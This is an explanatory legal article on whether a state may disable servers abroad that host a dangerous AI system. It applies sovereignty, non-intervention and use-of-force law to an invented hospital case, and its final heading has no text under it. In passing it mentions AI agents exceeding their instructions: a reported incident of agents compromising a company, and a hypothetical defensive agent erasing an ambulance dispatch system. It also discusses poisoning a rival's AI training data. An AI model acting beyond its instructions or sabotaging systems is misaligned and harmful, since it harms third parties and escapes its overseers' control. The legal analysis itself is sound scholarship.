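# May a state disable a dangerous AI system's servers in another country? The international law of cross-border action

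## What is the question, and which rules apply?

Cross-border action against an AI system means that one state wipes, disconnects or destroys computers on another state's territory because a dangerous AI system runs on them. It is unsettled whether international law permits this. No treaty deals with it specifically and no court has ruled on it, so lawyers reason from general rules, most of them older than the internet. Some of these rules protect each state's authority over its own territory, one bans force between states, and a few allow a state, on limited grounds, to do what would otherwise be unlawful.

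The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents entered other parties' computer systems. Iranian strikes have also hit data centres. On 12 August 2026 the US president, Donald Trump, issued a memorandum that sets up a programme for vetted private companies to disrupt or destroy information systems on foreign networks, according to Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*. The memorandum is about cybercrime, not AI, but it permits the same act of disabling computer systems abroad.

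### The hospital case

Take an invented case. State A traces attacks on its hospital networks to copies of an AI system. The copies run on rented chips in a commercial data centre in State B. The same building serves 4,000 other customers, and one of them is B's ambulance dispatch. A has asked B to step in, and for six hours B has not answered. A's government has three options:

1. Delete the copies remotely. A's operators break into the rented machines and erase the AI system, and the rest of the building keeps running.
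2. Shut the building down by cyber means. A's operators disable its network, power or cooling from a distance, and all 4,000 customers lose service, the ambulance dispatchers among them.
3. Strike it. A destroys the building with a missile or a bomb.

A is the acting state. B is the host state, meaning the state where the servers are located, whoever owns or uses them. The facts omit details that a real government would probably not know either. Nobody in A can say who rented the chips, or whether that customer ordered the attacks or lost control of the system. B's silence might be a refusal, but it might equally mean that the request has not reached the right office. Six hours is not long for a foreign ministry, but it may be very long for the hospitals, since AI has already made cyber activities faster and more autonomous, as one of the legal discussions in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon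 Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) notes.

### The order of a legal analysis

A lawyer advising A or B would ask whether the act breaches a rule, whether it is legally A's, and whether anything excuses it. These questions come from the law of state responsibility, which covers when a state is responsible for a wrong and what it then owes. The standard text is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), usually shortened to the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a UN body of jurists that writes down and develops international law. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is legally its own and breaches one of its international obligations.

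The Articles set the general conditions for a state's responsibility and its consequences, which the International Law Commission calls "secondary rules". The "primary rules", the obligations a state might break, are found elsewhere, and three matter most for A. Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its territory. The rule of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other is free to decide for itself. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force. On the majority view, only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, which give the victim a right to defend itself. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, drew this distinction in 1986, when it ruled on US support for rebels in Nicaragua.

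The three options fall at different points on this scale. Under settled law, a missile strike on B's territory is a use of force. States disagree about whether a quiet remote deletion breaks any rule at all, which matters a great deal in practice because A needs a legal excuse only if the deletion breaches B's sovereignty. The shutdown falls somewhere between the two, depending largely on what happens to the people who relied on the building.

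Attribution, the link that makes conduct count as a state's own, is easy to establish if A's military or intelligence service carries out the operation. Article 4 covers every state organ, and under Article 7 a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their orders. Attribution is harder when the operator is private. A hacker in A who deletes the copies on his own initiative has probably committed a crime, but his act alone does not put A in breach. If a company acts on A's instructions, Article 8 attributes its conduct to A. The firms in the American programme would work under federal authorisation and oversight, so it is fair to infer that the United States would be responsible for what they did abroad, though no tribunal has tested this. The memorandum would not help as a defence, because under Article 3 an act that a state's own law permits can still be wrongful in international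 law.

Attribution matters for the attacks on the hospitals as well as for the deletion. A needs an excuse only if the deletion counts as its own act, and which excuses it can use depends on whether the attacks count as B's act. A commercial data centre is not an organ of B, and nothing in the hospital case shows that B's government ran or directed the AI system. A may therefore know exactly which building the attacks came from and still have no wrongful attack by a state to respond to. B might have breached a duty of its own by not stopping the harm, but that is a separate wrong with separate conditions.

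### What can excuse the act

Chapter V of the Articles contains six "circumstances precluding wrongfulness". If one of them applies, an act that would otherwise breach an obligation is not wrongful:

- Consent (Article 20): B has validly agreed to the act, and A stays within what B agreed to.
- Self-defence (Article 21): A responds to an armed attack, within the limits of the Charter.
- Countermeasures (Article 22): B has broken an obligation to A, and A breaks one in return, without force, to make B comply.
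- Force majeure (Article 23): an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible for A to keep the rule.
- Distress (Article 24): the person who acts has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care.
- Necessity (Article 25): the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and it does not seriously impair an essential interest of B.

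Force majeure does not apply, because A is choosing to act and could leave B's servers alone. Distress does not apply either, even though lives are at risk in the hospitals. The Commission's commentary requires a special relationship between the person who acts and the people in danger, such as that between a pilot who enters foreign airspace in an emergency and the passengers the pilot is trying to save. It leaves general emergencies to the plea of necessity. The remaining grounds are consent, self-defence, countermeasures and necessity.

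Consent and self-defence can make a use of force lawful, but countermeasures cannot, because Article 50 excludes force from them, and on the usual view necessity cannot either. So if the cyber shutdown was classified as a use of force in the earlier step, A loses two of its four possible grounds, whatever the condition of its hospitals.

Under Article 27, a state that relies on an excuse must obey the rule again once the circumstance ends. The article leaves open whether the state owes compensation for material loss, so A might lawfully delete the copies on grounds of necessity and still face a claim from B for the damage.

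Authorisation by the UN Security Council is a separate lawful route, outside this list. According to an opinion article in The National, *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026), the drafters of the Charter took the right to resort to force away from individual states and gave it to the Council. States keep the right of self-defence until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. Under Chapter VII, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, and Article 41 expressly mentions interrupting means of communication. If those measures would be inadequate, it may authorise force under Article 42. With a resolution that covers the operation, A would need none of the excuses above. But a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, and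 A may not have time to get one, because its hospitals have already been waiting for six hours.

### Where the rules come from

The UN Charter binds all 193 UN members and prevails over other treaties where they conflict. Most of the other relevant rules are customary international law, which is unwritten and binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*. Showing that a custom exists requires evidence of both the practice and the acceptance. For operations against foreign servers, the practice is hard to find because states usually conduct them in secret and seldom explain them in legal terms.

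Judgments of the International Court of Justice bind only the parties to the case, but other states and tribunals treat the Court's account of customary international law as close to authoritative. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that the ban on force is part of customary law as well as treaty law. The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, which is one reason it has never decided a case about a cyber operation.

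The Articles on State Responsibility are not a treaty. The International Law Commission wrote them, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them, in Resolution 56/83 of 12 December 2001. The Commission described its work as "codification and progressive development", meaning that parts of the text record existing custom and others go somewhat beyond it. An article therefore binds A only so far as it reflects custom. The core provisions largely do. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the Court applied the Commission's main rules on attribution as customary law. Some of the provisions on countermeasures are less firmly established as custom.

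None of these texts mentions AI, and only some of the states' later statements mention computers. Governments agree that the older law applies. A 2015 General Assembly resolution welcomed the conclusion that international law, and the Charter in particular, applies to information technology. Governments have made less progress on how it applies. A UN working group finished five years of talks in July 2025 with a report that reaffirmed the existing rules and, according to an article in The National, added nothing new.

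Two kinds of document address the gap. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) was written by nineteen international law experts under the direction of Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College. The first edition, in 2013, dealt with the most severe operations, those that amount to force or take place in armed conflict. The second added the everyday incidents below that line, so it covers all three of A's options. It sets out numbered rules on which the experts agreed, with a commentary that records where they disagreed. NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn led the drafting, but the Manual is not NATO doctrine, though newspapers sometimes describe it that way. The Centre says it represents the views of the experts alone, not of NATO, the Centre or any state. It counts as scholarly writing, a subsidiary means of determining what the law is. Most governments published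 their own views after 2017, so a rule in the Manual may have gained or lost support since.

These published views are called national positions. The CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities* (2025), by Kubo Mačák, Talita Dias and Agnes Kasper, counts a document as a national position if a state organ has issued it publicly and in writing to express specific legal views on the subject. Mačák also leads the team behind the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of such positions. At its 2025 update, the Toolkit held the views of 35 states and common positions of the African Union and the European Union, according to the University of Exeter's *Award-winning cyber law resource has 2025 update* (2025). Maddern's *New study reveals how national cyber positions can shape the future* (2026), which reports Mačák's latest research, puts the number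 of states at 37 in October 2026, most of them in the global North. Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the same figure.

Thirty-seven states is fewer than one in five UN members. More than 100 states have some stated view if members of the two regional bodies are counted, but a common position is a looser commitment than a state's own statement. The African Union (2024) described its common position as a non-exhaustive contribution that may evolve with the technology.

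The legal weight of a state's position is disputed. Kasper, who heads the CCDCOE's law branch, described the range of opinion to a Council of Europe committee of legal advisers in September 2025, after discussions with officials from 46 states. Very few thought that a position could bind the state that issued it as a unilateral promise. Many thought that it could help to interpret a treaty such as the Charter, and that a precise enough statement could serve as *opinio juris*. Experts split on whether it could also count as state practice. If it could, a single document could supply both elements of customary law, and a government could help to make law about operations that no one had ever carried out.

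The stricter view seems safer for the hospital case. A government's declaration that remote deletion would breach its sovereignty is good evidence of what it believes the law to be, but weaker evidence of what states do when their own hospitals are under attack. Government positions also lack detail on some points where A would need it. Kasper's participants, asked which topics governments neglect, named due diligence, evidence and compensation, among others. In the hospital case, those topics correspond to what B should have done in the six hours, how sure A must be that it has the right machines, and who pays if an ambulance goes to the wrong address.

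## Does remote interference with a foreign server breach sovereignty?

A few governments deny that sovereignty is a rule that a remote cyber operation can break. Those that accept the rule disagree about how much an operation must do to break it.

### Rule or principle?

The British government denies that sovereignty alone prohibits remote interference with a foreign server. In a May 2018 speech, Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, accepted that sovereignty is fundamental to international law but would not derive from it a specific ban on entering another state's networks without consent. He said "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law". Schmitt (2020) points out in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that, on this view, no cyber operation ever violates the sovereignty of the state it enters. A British lawyer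 assessing an operation therefore starts with the rule against intervention or the ban on force. Suella Braverman, a later Attorney General, confirmed the position in 2022.

The American view is less definite. Paul Ney, general counsel of the US Defense Department, said in March 2020 that state practice was too limited to show a general customary ban on remote operations below the level of intervention or force. He noted similarities with the British view but did not adopt it outright. According to *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026), the United States accepted in its 2021 national position that a remote operation may break international law "in certain circumstances". The position does not commit the country to treating sovereignty as a separate rule.

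The older case law favours the other side. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel killed more than forty British sailors. The Royal Navy then swept the channel without Albania's consent and collected mines as evidence. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, although it did Albania no material damage and Britain had been the victim of the mines. If the same rule covers remote operations, A's position looks uncomfortably like Britain's. Wright would presumably answer that the Navy was physically in Albanian waters, and that a ban on entering computers remotely needs its own support in state practice.

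Most governments that have addressed the point treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can breach. Schmitt listed France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Austria and Switzerland among them in 2020, and NATO's doctrine for cyberspace operations of that year also treated it as a rule, with a British reservation. The African Union's common position (2024) includes an "obligation to respect the territorial sovereignty of States", quoted in the CCDCOE's *Cyber espionage against government departments*. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports a later comparison of NATO members' published views by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu of the CCDCOE. Seventeen of the 32 allies have positions of their own, and ten more are covered only by the EU members' joint declaration of November 2024. Most allies treat sovereignty as a rule, while Britain, with some American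 support, treats it as a guiding principle.

The newest positions add to this majority, with varying precision. Colombia accepts that violations of sovereignty can be wrongful acts, but it sets no threshold and says states need to develop their views further, especially where several jurisdictions are involved (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Colombia, *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, 2025). Thailand affirmed in July 2025 that sovereignty applies in full, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025). New Zealand and South Korea issued positions in the same period. Slovenia's 2026 position sets out a detailed test.

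These numbers are not conclusive, because customary law is not decided by majority vote. The states most affected carry particular weight, and Britain and the United States are among the most active cyber powers. Under the persistent objector doctrine, a state that openly opposes a rule while it is forming may stay outside it, so Britain could argue that the rule does not bind it even if it binds every other state. Still, the case for the rule seems stronger. Courts already apply it to physical intrusions that cause no damage, and no other NATO ally has fully adopted Britain's position. But the majority has not agreed on the rule's content. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), put sovereignty and intervention first among the areas that still needed structured discussion.

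### How much interference is too much?

Under Rule 4 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The manual's experts recognised that an operation can do this either by infringing the other state's territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions, such as holding elections, collecting taxes and policing.

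The experts judged breaches of territorial integrity by their effects. They agreed that physical damage or injury can violate sovereignty, and that a loss of functionality sometimes does, most clearly when the owner has to repair or replace hardware. Some would also include cases where the owner must reinstall the operating system or other data the machine needs to do its job. They reached no consensus on operations with lesser effects, such as planting malware, causing a large but temporary outage, or deleting data without any physical or functional consequence. Interference with governmental functions, by contrast, can violate sovereignty without causing any damage.

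The Netherlands and Germany have endorsed this approach, according to the CCDCOE's Cyber Law Toolkit. Germany adds that minor physical effects and functional impairments below a certain level do not by themselves breach sovereignty. France has a much stricter test, under which any unauthorised penetration of its systems by a state breaches sovereignty, and CCDCOE lawyers record a similar view from Iran. The African Union's members likewise regard unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure on foreign territory as unlawful, whatever the effects. Austria's 2024 paper extends the reasoning to industrial espionage by computer.

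Slovenia is closer to the Tallinn experts, but more definite. It holds that a breach generally consists of physical damage or injury, a "temporary or permanent loss of functionality", or interference with governmental functions, and that the acting state must intend the harm. Ownership of the infrastructure makes no difference, so B could complain about an operation against a private data centre. New Zealand took a position in 2020 that fits A's situation unusually well. It said that territorial sovereignty does not prevent a state from taking necessary measures, with minimally destructive effects, to defend itself against malicious cyber actors.

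According to ComplexDiscovery, most NATO allies would consider it a breach of sovereignty to cause substantial harm on another state's territory, but not to cause negligible effects. They judge everything in between case by case.

### The deletion

A's operators must first break into the rented machines and find the copies. Under the Tallinn approach, this is much like espionage, which most states do not treat as unlawful in itself. France and the African Union would already consider it a breach of sovereignty, so A would need a legal excuse even before erasing any files.

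The erasure is harder to classify. Nothing breaks, and the data centre could rent the same chips to someone else an hour later. Whether functionality has been lost depends on whether one looks at the machines or at the customer's AI system, which will not run again until the customer installs another copy. The Tallinn experts wrote about the functionality of cyber infrastructure, which suggests the machines. But those who would count reinstallation as a loss of functionality were thinking of data that a machine needs for its intended purpose, and these machines were meant to run this model. B therefore has an argument, and no court or treaty settles it. Slovenia's wording helps B a little, since the loss may be permanent and A certainly intends it, while Germany's exclusion of minor impairments helps A.

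B can also argue that A has usurped a governmental function. It is up to B's police and courts to decide which programs are too dangerous to run on B's territory, and to remove them by compulsion. In a closely parallel case, the Tallinn experts thought that a state violates sovereignty if it takes over the control servers of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) abroad to gather evidence for a prosecution, even if it damages nothing. It is an open question whether that view also covers a military unit acting only to stop the attacks.

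The deletion is therefore a breach on the French and African Union view, lawful on the British view, and a close case for most governments in between. Because A cannot control which view B will take, a cautious adviser would assume a breach and prepare an excuse. A can still deny the breach and plead the excuse in the alternative.

### The shutdown

A would find it much harder to defend shutting down the whole building, because all 4,000 customers would lose service. Slovenia counts even a temporary loss of functionality as a breach. The Tallinn experts disagreed about outages that end when someone restarts the system, but they agreed that it is a breach if the owner has to replace hardware, as would happen if A disabled the cooling and the chips overheated. The loss of ambulance dispatch would strengthen B's case further. If B's public authorities run the service, A has interfered with a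 governmental function, however short the outage. If patients die for want of an ambulance, there is physical harm too.

B's claim may be stronger if it had already designated its data centres as critical infrastructure. Tsvetelina van Benthem, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), notes that Britain did this in 2024 and plans to class them as essential services. She suggests that such labels, besides their effects in domestic law, may affect how obligations based on sovereignty apply. The effect in the hospital case is probably modest, because B cannot turn a commercial building into a governmental function by listing it. But a listing would be evidence that B regarded the services inside as essential, and A could hardly claim not to have known.

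Van Benthem also considers accidents, in which a defensive AI model interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. She points to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that develops computational tools. If A sent its own AI agent to hunt for the copies, and the agent also erased the dispatch system without instructions, the erasure would still be attributable to A. Schmitt explains that a military unit's operation with an autonomous capability counts as the state's own act whatever the unit foresaw. It is less clear whether the rule of sovereignty requires intent, a question the International Law Commission left to each primary rule. Slovenia's test includes intention, so on its reading A might escape responsibility under this rule for erasing the dispatch system. B would answer that this rewards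 a state for using tools it cannot predict. Few other governments have said clearly whether they require intent.

### Does removing a program coerce the host state?

Britain relies on the rule of non-intervention instead of sovereignty, so the limits of that rule matter most to states that share its view. Under the International Court of Justice's judgment in the Nicaragua case, a state breaches the rule only if it coerces another state on a matter the other state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. Lawyers call these matters the *domaine réservé*. The Court found that the United States had breached the rule by financing, training, arming and supplying the contra rebels. Rule 66 of the Tallinn Manual restates the ban for cyber operations.

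Coercion is the difficult element of prohibited intervention. On the narrower reading, an act is coercive only if it is designed to make the other state act, or refrain from acting, against its will. On the wider reading, taking away the state's control over a protected matter is enough. Slovenia's paper contains elements of both readings, since it describes coercive means as intentionally depriving a state of its ability to control or govern protected matters, and also holds that the intervening state should intend to change the other's behaviour.

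On the narrower reading, the deletion is not coercion, because A is not using it to get anything from B's government. The program belongs to an unidentified customer, and B remains free to let the customer reinstall it. The wider reading helps B more, since deciding which AI systems may operate on its territory looks like a matter for B alone, and A has made that decision in its place. But in the hospital case B has been silent for six hours and has not decided anything. B's argument would be stronger if it had examined the system and ruled that it could stay, because A would then be overriding an actual choice. It would be stronger still if the system belonged to B's own national AI programme and A erased it to end the programme. Even then, A could reply that no state is free to decide that hospitals abroad should come under attack from its territory.

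The shutdown is a harder case, even for a government that follows the British view. Braverman said in 2022 that covert operations which coercively prevent essential medical services would breach the rule, and her examples included disrupting the systems that control emergency medical transport. Colombia gives interference with the systems of public agencies as an example. A would have knowingly disabled one of the services that Britain singled out, although it did not aim at the ambulances.

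In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, based on their 2024 book chapter, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider a more aggressive operation. They ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data on which China trains its AI, in order to slow China's AI development. They think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force. Under the rule of non-intervention, the operation might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. The source of the data and its value to the project would also matter. They conclude that carefully designed sabotage might break no rule of international law, though they do not recommend it.

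Their argument is persuasive on force and plausible on coercion, though one could object that slowing China's AI programme would deprive China of control over its own policy. The larger weakness is that they examine only those two rules. The sabotage would be unlawful at the moment of entry under the African Union's test. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether making a program work differently breaches sovereignty. Their conclusion therefore holds only if Wright's view of sovereignty is correct, or if the effects stay below whatever threshold applies. Corn had defended a position close to Wright's in a 2017 article with Robert Taylor.

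Corn and Jensen also conclude that China's AI research is extremely unlikely to be an armed attack on the United States, and usually not an unlawful intervention either. That rules out self-defence and, on their account, the usual basis for countermeasures. A state that wants to disable a foreign AI system before the system has harmed anyone would be in a similar position. The dispute over sovereignty matters more for such a state than for A, because A can cite the attacks on its hospitals.

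### Why states may change sides

A government's view of sovereignty tends to follow its interests. A strict rule protects a state's own networks but limits its intelligence services' freedom to enter foreign ones. Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University in Japan, argues that AI is changing this calculation for the powers that preferred a loose rule. By January 2026, governments in more than 50 countries had started nearly 130 programmes to build AI free of foreign control. Britain calls its AI computing capacity a critical strategic asset. The United States imposed export controls on advanced model weights, the files that contain a trained system, but rescinded them in May 2025.

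The most serious threats to AI assets do little visible damage. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original working normally, so the theft falls outside a test based on damage or loss of functionality. Someone who poisons training data may plant a fault that nobody notices for years. Neither operation obviously coerces a government. A state that holds the British view would have no clear ground for calling the theft unlawful and, without a breach, no right to take countermeasures. Kurosaki thinks that customary law is moving towards the French and African position and that AI may speed up this shift, though he does not urge Washington to adopt that position.

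Kurosaki's account of the incentives is convincing, but there is less evidence that governments are acting on them. The African Union's 55 members are a large bloc, yet Slovenia, aware of these developments, still chose a test based on effects in 2026, and most NATO allies would not count negligible intrusions as breaches. Kurosaki also reports that the United States has opposed a dedicated group on international law within the UN's new cyber forum. A government that wants to protect its model weights could also ask for a special rule on theft and keep its freedom in other cases.

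A state that adopts the strict rule also restricts its own operations, including those it may want to carry out in the hospital case. Japan accepts sovereignty as a rule but finds a breach only where there are harmful effects, and it has authorised its own services to access and neutralise hostile servers. If it moved to the French test to protect its AI laboratories, every such operation on foreign territory would be a breach unless one of the excuses applied.

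## When is disabling a data centre a use of force or an armed attack?

States disagree less about the use of force than about sovereignty. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, surveyed states' published positions on the law of resorting to force. They found that no state denies that a cyber operation can be a use of force, and that every state that has addressed the question looks at the operation's consequences. States disagree about operations that stop a service without breaking anything, as a shutdown of the data centre might.

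### What counts as force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence", as well as force that conflicts with the UN's purposes in any other way. A might argue that the ban does not cover a narrow operation against one program, because A does not want to take B's territory or control its government. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Britain about its minesweeping in the Corfu Channel. The ban also covers threats, so if A told B that it would bomb the data centre at noon unless B stepped in, the threat would be unlawful whenever the bombing itself would be.

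The Charter does not define force. The usual test comes from the Nicaragua case, in which the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador against rebels that it said Nicaragua was arming. The Court distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by an operation's "scale and effects". Sending armed bands over a border could be an armed attack, but a mere frontier incident was not. Supplying rebels with weapons was not an armed attack either, although arming and training them could be a use of force.

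Three rules in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* apply this to cyber operations. Rule 68 repeats the Charter's ban. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber use of force. Rule 71 uses the Court's test of scale and effects to decide whether a cyber operation is an armed attack. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, no state has objected to the use of that test in Rule 69, and NATO's doctrine adopts it. The comparison is easy when an operation breaks something or hurts someone. Poland gives the example of permanent and significant damage to a power plant, and Israel gives the example of hacking a railway to make trains collide.

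Most states therefore accept that an operation can be a use of force, in breach of Article 2(4), without being an armed attack that entitles the victim to respond with force. The United States holds that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force, although the response must still be necessary and proportionate. Its contribution to the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) uses one expression, "use of force / armed attack", for both. ComplexDiscovery reports that Richard Visek, then acting legal adviser at the State Department, acknowledged in 2024 that many other states distinguish the two. Schmitt and Pakkam call the American position an outlier.

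### The three options against the Tallinn factors

In Nicaragua, the Court also counted arming and training rebels as force, so force need not itself destroy anything. To judge cyber operations that do no physical damage, the Tallinn experts listed factors that governments would probably weigh, building on work Schmitt published in the late 1990s. These factors predict how states will react and are not legal criteria, a caution the Dutch government repeats. The table applies the eight main factors to the hospital case. The ratings are inferences, and "high" means the factor points towards force.

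| Factor | 1. Remote deletion | 2. Cyber shutdown | 3. Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: harm to people and property | Low | Low if everything restarts, high if chips burn out or patients die | High |
| Immediacy: how soon the effects appear | High | High | High |
| Directness: how closely the act leads to the harm | High | High for the outage, lower for a late ambulance | High |
| Invasiveness: how far the act intrudes on B | Medium | High | High |
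| Measurability: how easily one can count the effects | High | Medium | High |
| Military character: links to military operations | High if soldiers do it | High if soldiers do it | High |
| State involvement | High | High | High |
| Presumptive legality: whether the law normally allows such acts, as it does economic pressure | Medium | Medium to high | High |
| Likely classification | Not force | Force if there is serious damage or death, otherwise disputed | Force, and probably an armed attack |

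The deletion scores high on several factors but is still very unlikely to be a use of force. Immediacy, directness and state involvement hardly distinguish it from the missile, because almost any competent government operation has all three. The experts treated severity as the only factor that can settle the question on its own, and the deletion breaks no hardware and hurts nobody. They also mentioned the political climate, the attacker's record and the nature of the target, and left the list open, so a government has some room to reach the answer it wants. Schmitt and Pakkam observe that states pick different factors from the list and add their own.

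The missile strike requires no such analysis. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombardment of another state's territory, and by the same reasoning the Iranian strikes on data centres would be uses of force. A could still argue that one missile is too small to be an armed attack. That argument seems weak, since in 2003 the Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be enough.

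### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known cyber operation to have destroyed machinery. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has formally acknowledged it. The worm reached the controllers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges failed. No deaths were reported.

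The Tallinn experts agreed that the worm was a use of force because it physically destroyed equipment. They disagreed on whether it was also an armed attack. Some thought the damage was grave enough to make it one, unless the attackers could claim anticipatory self-defence (defence against an attack that is about to happen).

Governments have not adopted the experts' classification of Stuxnet. Corn and Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, note that many people argue that Stuxnet was a use of force but that no state has said so, not even Iran, the victim. In 2020, Iran's armed forces published a test under which force includes cyber operations that cause material damage in a "widespread and grave manner". The loss of centrifuges at one plant may not meet that test. Stuxnet is therefore much better evidence of expert opinion than of what states accept, though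 the experts' conclusion fits what most governments now say about physical damage.

The closest parallel to the Natanz worm would be for A to shut down the data centre through its cooling system, manipulating industrial controls in B until expensive equipment failed. Chips usually switch themselves off before they burn, so A could argue that it expected an outage but no damage. That argument would matter under Australia's test, which depends on the consequences A intended or could reasonably have expected. Most commentators think a state must intend to use force to breach Article 2(4), while others would hold A responsible for any forcible effect it could reasonably have expected when it launched the operation.

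### A shutdown that breaks nothing

Suppose instead that A takes the building's network offline for two days and every machine then restarts undamaged. *Scenario 03* of the CCDCOE's Cyber Law Toolkit examines a similar invented case, in which one state's intelligence service cuts the electricity to tens of thousands of homes in another, many of them for days. Technicians have to restart the network by hand, but nobody is hurt and nothing is physically damaged. *Scenario 03* doubts that this is a use of force and treats the lack of destruction as weighing strongly against an armed attack. It also notes that a minority of the Tallinn experts thought severe effects on critical infrastructure could be an armed attack even without destruction.

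France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Singapore and other states have since moved towards that minority view, treating loss of function as a kind of damage that can even amount to an armed attack. Their threshold is high, however. Ireland requires a significant scale and effects comparable to those of a conventional armed assault, and Singapore refers to a sustained, long-term outage of its critical infrastructure.

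France has the most detailed position. According to the CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, an operation with no physical effects may still be a use of force, depending on its origin, whether the instigator is military, how deeply it intrudes, its actual or intended effects, and the nature of its target. One example France gives is penetrating its military systems to compromise its defences. France also accepts that economic damage can make an operation an armed attack, for example if the consequences would paralyse large parts of the country's activity. It does not consider a use of force with limited or reversible effects an armed attack.

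The Netherlands is more cautious. It says only that it cannot rule out that a cyber operation with a very serious financial or economic impact is a use of force. It sees no international consensus on whether an operation that causes no deaths or physical destruction can be an armed attack. Germany looks at effects and accepts Rule 71's comparison with conventional attacks. Norway says that sabotage of a state's financial and banking system may be a use of force, and Denmark says much the same of a malfunction that causes significant economic damage. The American text focuses on death, injury and physical destruction.

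A serious objection to counting economic loss is that states have long agreed that economic sanctions are not force. Schmitt and Pakkam ask why a hack that costs a country a billion dollars should be force if sanctions that cost it the same are not. One possible answer is that a state imposing sanctions withholds its own trade, whereas a hacker disables what belongs to someone else. That explains why the hack might be unlawful, but not why it should be force, since theft also takes what belongs to someone else. The CCDCOE's *Use of force* argues that the proposal to count any disruption serious enough to affect a state's security would also include many kinds of political and economic pressure.

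States have passed up a chance to clarify when a cyber operation amounts to force. The National (2026) reports that a proposed sentence that would have done so was removed after objections.

In the hospital case, most governments would probably not consider a two-day outage for 4,000 customers a use of force. France could, if A's military ran the operation. Even so, a reversible outage in one building would hardly be an armed attack, since it would not paralyse any large part of B's economy. An outage at a data centre on which B's banks or hospitals relied would be a much closer case. So would deleting the only copy of a model worth billions, although nothing in the hospital case suggests that A's target is the only copy.

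Deaths would change the assessment. The American test is whether the operation "proximately" causes death, and A would argue that a heart attack, not the shutdown, killed a patient who waited too long for an ambulance. The Australian test includes indirect consequences that A could reasonably have expected, and A could expect deaths if dispatchers lost their system. One death might not give the operation the scale of an armed attack, but A would then find it very hard to call the shutdown harmless.

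The Tallinn experts, France, Singapore and NATO accept that related operations by the same attacker can together amount to an armed attack. If A shut down ten of B's data centres in a month, B could count their combined effects when judging whether it had suffered an armed attack.

France also says that a cyber operation is an "attack" whenever the targeted system stops providing its service and the other side has to act to restore it, even if the loss is temporary. This definition applies to the conduct of a war that has already begun. It does not lower the threshold for an armed attack under Article 51, the Charter's provision on self-defence.

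### What depends on the classification

If the shutdown is a use of force, A cannot justify it as a countermeasure and probably cannot plead necessity either. The American, Dutch and French positions all rule out forcible countermeasures, and France does so even in response to a use of force. France also requires measures taken under necessity to remain peaceful. The Netherlands and Australia list self-defence, Security Council action and the agreement of the territorial state as the situations in which force is lawful, and neither lists necessity.

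A therefore has a strong legal reason to choose the deletion, or at least an outage that B can reverse, over anything that destroys equipment. The choice matters more here than it would if B's government had launched the attacks. If A uses force without B's consent or a Security Council resolution, its only legal justification is self-defence, and states dispute whether that covers force against an attacker that is not a state.

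The classification of A's operation also determines how B may lawfully respond. After an armed attack, B could use force in self-defence and ask its allies to join in. Its response must be necessary and proportionate but need not be in kind, so it could answer a cyber operation with missiles. But if A's operation was over and no more were coming, B would struggle to show that force was necessary. If the operation fell short of an armed attack, most states consider that B could respond only with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, and with countermeasures that do not involve force.

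The American view has a drawback for the United States. If American operators burned out the chips in a foreign data centre, and that was a use of force, the host state would have a right of self-defence under the American view that it might not have under other states' views.

A faces a similar difficulty with its own hospitals. To claim self-defence, it must argue that disabling hospital networks can amount to an armed attack. If its threshold is low enough to include an outage that delayed treatment, B can apply the same threshold to the disruption of its ambulance dispatch. The two cases may differ in scale, and the hospital attacks came first, but A cannot consistently count delayed treatment as violence only when it happens in A.

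### Is the force aimed at the host state?

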